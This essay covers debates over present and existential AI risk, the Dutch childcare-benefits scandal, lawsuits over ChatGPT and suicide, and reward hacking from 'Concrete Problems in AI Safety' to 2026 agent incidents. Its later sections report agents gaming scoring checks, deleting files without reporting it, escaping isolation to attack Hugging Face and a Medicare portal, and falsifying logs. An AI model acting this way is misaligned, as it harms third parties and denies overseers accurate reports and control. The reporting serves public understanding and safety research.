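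If the distraction argument is right, reading the extinction headlines should have made people less worried about immediate harms. The table shows the effect of those headlines in points on the scale.

| What people judged | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
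| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5% test by luck, so the researchers required stronger evidence for each.

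Only one of the seven results about immediate harm suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from it. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten. The BMJ article describes this contrast, but it narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold (0.051 against 0.05), and the larger June experiment found no such effect. The February result points the other way. Reading about one danger may have made people readier to believe in others.

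Participants were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. They rated AI as more capable of causing them and more likely to do so, but thought both kinds of harm would matter about equally if they occurred. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* by testing campaign messages on 1,063 people. They found that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI, whereas campaigns about extinction had failed to mobilise the public for long.

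So reading five headlines about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, but the experiments measured opinions in one sitting, and years of coverage could have a different effect. People can also rate both dangers highly on a scale, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Hoes described the finding accurately when she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones (University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*).

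### Research papers, summits and laws

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 research papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook papers on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none made it central.

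Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. The classifier had to put each paper in exactly one category. "Ethics" meant research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and "safety" meant research on controlling or securing highly capable systems. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore count as ethics almost automatically, so the near absence of race from the safety papers is weaker evidence than it seems. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the definitions were their main design decision, but the growth of safety research is too large to be an artefact of them.

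The growth also doesn't show that safety displaced ethics. The three ethics conferences in the sample published 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025, a 3.3-fold increase, while the whole sample grew 2.9-fold. Some of those papers may not be about ethics in the classifier's sense, and ethics may have lost ground at the big technical conferences, but the field doesn't seem to have lost its researchers to work on existential risk.

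A better example from Silva and Oduro is the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which say what a company will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Nearly all of them concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. Most don't require the company to act if its model systematically disadvantages Black users in housing or employment, though Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. Discrimination law still applies to these companies, but lawsuits usually come after a model is released, while a threshold in a framework can stop the release.

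The British government has changed its priorities too. It hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed this the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new remit included chemical weapons, but also fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. Crime and national security displaced bias, and that is hard to attribute to the pause letter, even though it resembles what the distraction argument predicts.

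The summits that followed Bletchley suggest that people worried about bias and people worried about extinction may be fighting over a small share of politicians' time, while economic competition takes most of it. At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The 2026 meeting in New Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit. Extinction had slipped down the agenda, but the attention went largely to investment and growth rather than to gig workers or artists.

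Legislatures have passed laws on both present harms and future risks. The European Union's AI Act regulates the most powerful models, and also bans some uses of AI and sets rules for systems used in hiring and lending. California passed SB 53, on catastrophic risks, and a law on companion chatbots within weeks of each other in 2025. In October 2023, even the Future of Life Institute joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in calling for laws on "both present harms and emerging threats".

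Grant totals would be harder to interpret. If a donor gives $100 million to prevent extinction but would otherwise have spent it on pandemics or personal luxuries, people harmed by AI today lose nothing. Showing displacement would require finding funders who cut their work on present harms to pay for work on extinction. Displacement is more plausible for staff, because a talented graduate student who enters one field is unavailable to the other.

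### The case for preparing early

Even if work on future risks does take resources from present harms, it might be justified. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre for studying existential risk, makes this case in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a reply to Nature's editorial. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Similarly, an emergency department treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse.

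Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them the night before the launch. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests the risk of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for a technology that might endanger everyone.

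The argument is stronger because extinction is irreversible. A government can compensate people whom an algorithm has wrongly accused, however inadequately and late, but no one can compensate the victims of an extinction. Safeguards also take time. Airlines and hospitals developed their checklists by learning from accidents, and people can't learn from an accident that leaves no survivors. Decisions made now may also limit what people can do later, because a society that depends on a system will find it hard to switch off.

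Supporters of early preparation have usually also argued that hardly anyone is working on the problem, so each extra person makes a large difference. That was a strong argument in 2020, when one in 200 papers was about safety. By 2025, safety papers were about one in 16 at the conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, and outnumbered ethics papers. Someone who chose a field purely because it was neglected might now choose ethics. Supporters can now make only the weaker argument that there is still too little safety research relative to the danger, which depends on how large the danger is.

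### Uncertainty and accountability

Under Price's principle, we shouldn't ignore a small risk of disaster, but how much to spend on it also depends on how much good the spending would do. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction would save 8,000 of today's eight billion people on average, which could make it an excellent use of money. A project with a one-in-a-billion chance would save eight. Nobody can tell these two projects apart in advance, and a badly chosen project might make things worse, for instance by teaching companies how to build more capable systems.

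One danger is that anyone can claim any amount of money by describing a terrible enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In the Truthdig discussion, Gebru recalls that someone once told her AI was the most important thing to work on even if the chance of catastrophe had a string of zeros after the decimal point, which she found ridiculous. Price grants that the objection is reasonable in general, but says experts give far higher probabilities for AI. He is right about the experts' estimates, though these are judgements rather than measurements.

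In May 2023, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published that month, asked whether the experts believed their own warnings. It argued that if these leaders thought their systems might soon kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. This shows that some signatories may be insincere or may think the danger is further off, but not that they are wrong, since people can be right about a danger and still fail to act on it.

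Accountability is a better reason to focus on present harms. When a company's product injures someone, the company owes that person something, and it can't cancel the debt by giving money to a more important cause. A company that poisons a river has to clean it up, even if the same money would save more lives elsewhere. Gebru and colleagues made this kind of claim when they said that accountability lies with the builders of AI systems. People who might die in the future have a strong interest in what companies do now, but nobody has wronged them yet.

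This is an argument about who should pay. It supports liability, compensation and enforcement at the expense of the companies that caused the harm. It doesn't settle whether a university or a charity, which has injured nobody, should have its next researcher study biased hiring software or the control of superhuman machines. Some projects may also address both present harms and future risks. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on current problems could help to prevent extinction, and Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* points out that a flawed and not very intelligent system could kill millions if somebody connected it to nuclear weapons.

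### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge in public attention to the risk. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. In October Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

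These warnings count against the idea that talk of extinction is a marketing strategy. Coxon attacked his own employer by name, and Bengio was trying to deprive the companies of staff. The warnings also partly answer the 2023 objection, since one might expect resignation from someone who believed the danger was real and couldn't stop the work.

They don't establish how large the danger is. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and people who choose to work on a risk tend to think it is serious. But he knows the systems well, and his estimate is thousands of times higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging. If it is even roughly right, less time remains to prepare safeguards than has passed since Ng compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars.

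## Two present harms: a Dutch benefits scoring system and chatbots used by people in distress

Gebru and other critics call for more attention to present harms such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The officials picked some of those parents using a narrow AI system that only scored applications. Several American families allege that ChatGPT, a general-purpose system, has also done harm, and are suing OpenAI over the deaths of relatives who had confided in it.

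### How the Dutch system worked

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for high-income families to as much as 96% for low-income ones. It pays in advance, later works out what each family was entitled to, and reclaims any excess. About 583,000 households received the benefit in 2020, according to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

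Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" that the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began using in 2013. The model scored each application for the risk that it was inaccurate, using facts about the applicant that included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". People without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. The model also adjusted its calculations as it processed more cases, without a programmer making the changes.

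If an application scored high enough, the authorities suspended the family's payments and a civil servant reviewed the file by hand. The reviewer could see the score but not the information behind it, and so could not tell from the score what might be wrong. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to cover the cost of detecting them, which gave them a reason to find fault.

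Under the benefit rules, officials could reclaim a family's entire childcare benefit if a signature was missing from the nursery contract or the parents paid their own share late. Suppose a low-income family had childcare bills of €12,000 a year. The state would pay 96% of this, or €11,520, and the family would owe the other €480. If the family paid some of its share late, officials could demand the whole €11,520 back. A rich family that made the same mistake would have to return only €4,000, because it had received less.

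Officials could label parents as fraudsters for any error, however small. Those who had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 automatically got a further label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and lost the right to repay in instalments. Many who asked what they had done wrong got no answer. Some families lost their homes, and some parents lost their jobs or divorced.

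By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and the government had paid 19,000 of them at least €30,000 each. More came forward later. Four advisory bodies had warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, but the scandal became public only in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

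### The model, the officials and the law

In December 2021 the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million. It found that the benefits office had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in the risk model from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The office had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities until June 2020 without a legal basis. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that these records still covered 1.4 million people in 2018.

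The fine was a record for the authority, which set aside its usual limit of about €1 million per breach, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*. The compensation was over 200 times larger, since payments of at least €30,000 to 19,000 people come to at least €570 million. A fine on a ministry only moves public money from one account to another, so this one's main value was to establish that the tax authorities had broken the law. They received a further fine of €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate fraud blacklist, which held details of more than 244,000 people.

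Amnesty International concluded that the use of nationality amounted to racial profiling, though it described the model as "a small but important" part of the scandal. Figures from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, compare the odds of selection for people of foreign descent with the odds for other recipients. These figures help to separate the model's role from that of the people around it.

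| What happened to the recipient | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk model selected them | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| The special anti-fraud team (CAF) investigated them | 16.10 | No figure |
| Officials recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Officials put them on the blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If the model had selected 1% of the other recipients in 2014, a ratio of 8.39 would mean it selected about 8% of those of foreign descent. The equivalent figure for the anti-fraud team, which investigated childcare agencies and their customers in groups, would be 14%.

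The disparity was therefore larger where investigators chose the targets than where the model did. The ratios don't show why, since income or family size may explain part of each one, and a family that the model selected was more likely to end up with the other labels. Even so, the ratios make it hard to blame the algorithm alone for the discrimination.

The model influenced which families came under suspicion, but the law and the officials who applied it determined how much those families had to repay. If the tax authorities had picked files at random, they would have spread suspicion more fairly, but a family with a missing signature would still have had to repay everything. If they had kept the model but reclaimed only the amount in error, they would still have discriminated and suspended payments unfairly, but few families would have gone bankrupt.

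### Adam Raine and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family when he told it about his mental health. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his conversations. Fortune (2025) reports that the complaint also alleges that the systems detected how serious the conversations were, but that ChatGPT continued them because the company valued engagement over his safety.

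OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

Both sides' figures could be correct, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still continue a harmful conversation each time. Adam's history makes it harder to prove what caused his death, but it doesn't clear OpenAI, since a bad answer is most likely to hurt people who are already at risk.

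No court has decided the case. In January 2026 a judge in San Francisco joined it with others for the stages before trial. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases in all, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts 12. The cases share the question of whether GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was a defective product. In August another judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In November, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on the families in court, it was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

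The number of lawsuits has grown. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), Bernard and Hendrix list 13 complaints filed on two days in October. State attorneys general filed eight and private plaintiffs filed five, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Florida had already sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider similar claims.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of assuring people, especially parents, that its products were safe when they weren't. This may be easier to prove than the families' claims, because a state can try to show that a company misled its customers without having to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death.

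### More than a million people a week

Lawsuits can't show how often people in distress turn to a chatbot, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Sam Altman had just announced that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which would make that 1.2 million people a week, the number that ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported.

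By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share hadn't changed, it would amount to at least 1.35 million people a week. But OpenAI didn't publish an updated share, and better detection or different users could have raised or lowered it.

The estimate is rough because such conversations are rare, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 0.1% of 800 million users were at risk, and that a detector found 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everybody else. It would flag 640,000 people correctly and about 560,000 by mistake. The total would again be 1.2 million, but nearly half of those people would not be at risk, and the detector would have missed 160,000 people who were. These error rates are invented, but they show how a detector that seems accurate can be wrong about a large share of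 the people it flags.

The figure also doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. In American government surveys, about one adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with 800 million users will reach many people at risk. Some of them may get help from it. But the quality of the answers matters a great deal, because bad responses to just 1% of those 1.2 million people would affect 12,000 of them every week.

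OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 and published results for three kinds of conversation. Each score is the share of responses that an automated grader judged to comply with OpenAI's own guidelines.

| Type of conversation | Weekly users, by OpenAI's estimate | GPT-5 in August | GPT-5 in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% (1.2 million) | 77% | 91% |
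| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% (560,000) | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% (1.2 million) | 50% | 97% |

Some people belong in more than one row. OpenAI chose unusually difficult conversations for the test that produced the 91% figure, so the remaining 9% isn't the share of suicidal users whom ChatGPT fails. OpenAI estimated that the update had cut unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in ordinary use, but it didn't publish the rate before or after.

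### Testing a system with no fixed purpose

Gebru and Torres make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on their history of AGI. They argue that a system meant for any environment has no standard conditions to test it under. The maker of a child's car seat, by contrast, knows the child's weight range and the crash speed the seat must withstand. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems with a well-defined scope, because nobody can show that a system meant to do anything for anybody is safe.

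ChatGPT fits this description well. People, including teenagers, can use the same text box to ask about homework, get help with taxes or say that they are in despair.

The natural reply is to test such a system use by use, as regulators do with medicines. A regulator approves a drug for a particular condition after trials in people who have it. If the drug may also help with another condition, that use needs new trials, but nobody calls the drug untestable. OpenAI's table shows that developers can do something similar for chatbots. The table covers only three of ChatGPT's uses, but they are important ones, and the scores rose sharply in all three.

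The weakness of the reply is that nobody can test a use they haven't thought of. OpenAI had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm, and the August version of GPT-5 did best there. It did much worse in conversations about delusions and emotional reliance, which OpenAI added to its standard tests only in October. The scores come from different sets of questions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it launched the model, by which time hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT.

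Tests can leave out conditions that arise even in familiar uses. A question may look harmless by itself but alarming to anyone who has read the previous 50 messages, or last week's conversation. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that a further update had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If this means that the rate of safe responses rose by half, the earlier rate on these tests can't have been above 67%, or the new rate would exceed 100%. In that case, the newer tests must have been much harder, and the 95% figure depended a great deal on which conversations OpenAI had chosen.

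Experts also disagree about what a good answer is. When clinicians judged the same responses for OpenAI, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. That is a reason to distrust small differences between scores, but not a jump from 27% to 92%. The problem isn't specific to general-purpose systems, because experts would also disagree about the answers of a chatbot built only for counselling.

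OpenAI designed these tests and reported the results itself, so outside checks are valuable. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. ChatGPT and Claude generally answered the safest questions and declined to answer the most dangerous ones directly, but the chatbots were inconsistent on those in between. The models are out of date, and single questions are easier to test than months of conversation. Still, the study shows that outsiders can test one use of a general system without the developer's help.

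Gebru and Torres are right that no set of tests can support a general assurance of safety, because users will always find purposes that nobody has checked. But they are wrong if they mean that nobody can usefully test a general-purpose system. A company can honestly report how its chatbot performed in particular kinds of conversation with adults or teenagers, but those results don't justify telling parents that the product is simply safe, which the state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of having done.

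The lack of a defined scope also doesn't explain the Raine case very well. OpenAI knew about suicide-related use and tested for it. If the complaint is accurate, its systems even detected the danger in Adam's messages, and the failure was in what happened afterwards.

The Dutch scandal is stronger evidence against relying on scope. The risk model was very well scoped, with one task, a known set of inputs and a single output. Officials could easily have checked it for discrimination by scoring the same application twice, once with "yes" for Dutch citizenship and once with "no", and comparing the results. But according to Amnesty International, the tax authorities never assessed the model's effect on human rights before using it.

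The scoring system's narrow scope helped afterwards, because investigators could identify an unlawful input and the benefits office could stop using it. Developers can't fix a chatbot by removing one input. But narrowing a chatbot's scope wouldn't keep distressed people from using it, since a lonely teenager may confide in a program meant only for algebra. Its makers would still have to decide how it should respond, and test whether it does.

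### Audits, courts, laws and product changes

| Remedy | Dutch benefits | Chatbots | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and tests | The data protection authority examined the use of nationality | Mostly OpenAI's own tests, with some outside studies | They cover only what somebody thought to check |
| Liability | Compensation of at least €30,000 for each recognised victim | Suits by families and states, still undecided | It comes after the harm |
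| Legislation and administrative law | Fairer rules for reclaiming benefits | California's law on companion chatbots | It depends on enforcement |
| Changes to the system | Removing nationality from the model | Parental controls, better responses, notes on earlier warning signs | The operator decides what to change |

The most important remedy for Dutch parents was a court ruling, not a change to software. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned its earlier interpretation of the law and ruled that officials didn't have to reclaim the whole benefit when a family had failed to pay only part of what it owed. In the earlier example, a family that was late with part of its €480 would no longer automatically owe €11,520.

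Audits have been slower to take effect. The benefits office stopped using nationality in its model in 2018, but in August 2025 the data protection authority was still asking the tax administration for a plan to check its selection tools, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). The rules behind the request included a European one that restricts fully automated decisions. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times (2026).

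OpenAI has changed ChatGPT much faster. Within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, it introduced parental controls that can notify parents when a teenager may be in danger. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also kept short notes on warning signs from earlier conversations, for a limited time and for use only in serious cases. These notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, so some of them contain mistakes about a person's state of mind. The company has to weigh those mistakes against the risk of missing someone in danger.

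The timing suggests that lawsuits can prompt companies to act even before a verdict, though OpenAI had already been working on some of these problems. Companies can reverse voluntary changes, but California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, makes some of them compulsory. Operators must publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and must remind users they know are children to take breaks. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, so applying it doesn't require judging how intelligent the chatbot is.

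None of these remedies requires anyone to know whether general intelligence exists or when machines might have it. A judge can still decide whether GPT-4o was defective, and a Dutch official can still remove nationality from a scoring model.

AGI could still come up in court as a motive. The Raine family's lawyer told Fortune that the case would examine whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race. If OpenAI did cut corners because it believed the first company to reach AGI would gain an enormous advantage, that belief contributed to the harm. But a jury would only have to decide what the company did and why. It wouldn't have to decide whether AGI makes sense as a goal, because people can act recklessly in pursuit of a goal either way.

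Gebru and Torres propose that developers build only well-scoped systems. Such a rule would prevent anyone from deliberately building AGI, and would also rule out ChatGPT in its present form. Whether the rule is justified depends on how much good general-purpose systems do now and how much good or harm more capable ones would do later. By contrast, requiring developers to test how a chatbot responds to suicidal users before releasing it makes sense on almost any view of AGI, including that of someone who expects it next year.

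## From "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to the agent incidents of 2026

In June 2016 six researchers tried to find safety work that would be worth doing whatever anyone believed about AGI. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), listed five problems that people could study with the systems of the day. Three of the researchers worked at Google Brain, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

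"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Public discussion of accidents had concentrated on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents productively without these extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They didn't say the scenarios were impossible. They expected the same technical problems to matter more as AI grew more capable and took on more important jobs, so early work on them would be useful either way.

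They illustrated the five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What designers need to ensure | How the robot could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The system doesn't damage things its goal leaves out | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
| Reward hacking | It can't score well without doing the job | It switches off its vision so that it finds no mess |
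| Scalable oversight | It behaves well even though people can't check everything | It throws out somebody's phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | It can try new things without causing a disaster | It puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It copes with conditions unlike those it trained in | It has never seen a pet before, and washes one with soap |

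Side effects and reward hacking happen when the designer gives the system the wrong goal. Oversight becomes a problem when the goal is right but checking whether the system meets it takes too many resources to do often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause accidents even when the goal is right and easy to check.

These problems are only some of what was already going wrong with AI in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of them with real cases, looking for aspects of the harm that such a framework misses. The Dutch benefits scandal suggests one, because much of the harm there came from deliberate choices and a harsh law, which better methods for preventing accidents would not have changed. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on fairness and privacy but left both off their list. They picked the present problems that most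 resembled the ones people feared from future machines.

### The boat that didn't finish the race

That December, OpenAI published what became a famous example of reward hacking. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an AI agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

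The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

The agent had no reason to race, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a race takes two minutes and the course has 20 targets worth 100 points each. A boat that hits them all scores 2,000, while one that circles in the lagoon and hits three targets every ten seconds scores 3,600 in the same time. The agent pursued points, as its designers had told it to, but they had chosen the wrong thing to reward.

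DeepMind (2020) gives the general condition for avoiding this particular mistake. Extra rewards along the way can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer chooses a measure of progress Φ, such as distance along the course, and pays the agent the change in it:

extra reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

A boat gains points as it moves towards the finish and loses the same number if it goes back. A full circle returns it to where it started, so the gains and losses cancel out.

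This works for a boat race because distance along the course is easy to measure. Nobody has such a measure for well-written software or a happy customer, so companies reward something they can measure, such as whether a program passes its tests. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose designer notices that it uses more bleach when it cleans more. If the designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

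Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has general causes like this one, not just careless design. They expected it to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

### How often agents cheat

By 2026 companies were selling agents that could write software, run programs and manage files. In early December the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing how often such agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, assigned to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

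The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Faisal, and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
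| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The 2016 prediction was only partly right. Reward hacking did spread to far more complex systems, but some of the most capable models now do it least. Rates vary enormously among Google's own models, which suggests that a developer's choices matter a great deal. A more capable model may also cheat less because it can complete more tasks without cheating. If so, its rate could rise again on tasks that are too hard for it.

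Other tests have found very different rates of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the exercises legitimately. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in just 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark. The 37.1% is a share of passes and the 0.3% is a share of all logs, but that difference can't explain a hundredfold gap.

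Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating from 33.0% of attempts to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more when Kouremetis told them not to, but each model tried each exercise only once per set of instructions, so luck could explain some of that. Kouremetis works for a security company with a commercial interest in the problem. But *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AISI, also reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

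Less is known about cheating in everyday use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 online complaints from users about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 6% of them as reward hacking and 43% as overeagerness. It rated 41% as having done no real damage and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the figure for reward hacking is probably too low, because users who are fooled by a cheat don't know to report it.

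### The agent break-ins of 2026

The most serious known case of reward hacking began on 8 July, when OpenAI started testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened over the next five days. Unintended faults in the test made some exercises impossible, and agents given those exercises began looking for another way to get a passing score. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

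METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, and a much simpler cheat would have worked. So hundreds of agents attacked a real company to get round a check that apparently didn't exist. Agents joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task.

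The boat in the lagoon had exploited a fault in a game, alone and in plain view. These agents divided the work, and one of them sent assignments to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. They also researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

The investigation shows why oversight was on the 2016 list. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long records, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published report. The main findings are probably right, but the data was missing some of the activity of the agents under investigation.

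Another break-in happened in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to a November report in Information Age. The Australian government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The three-month delay matters as much as the breach, because a government can't protect people from an incident it doesn't know about.

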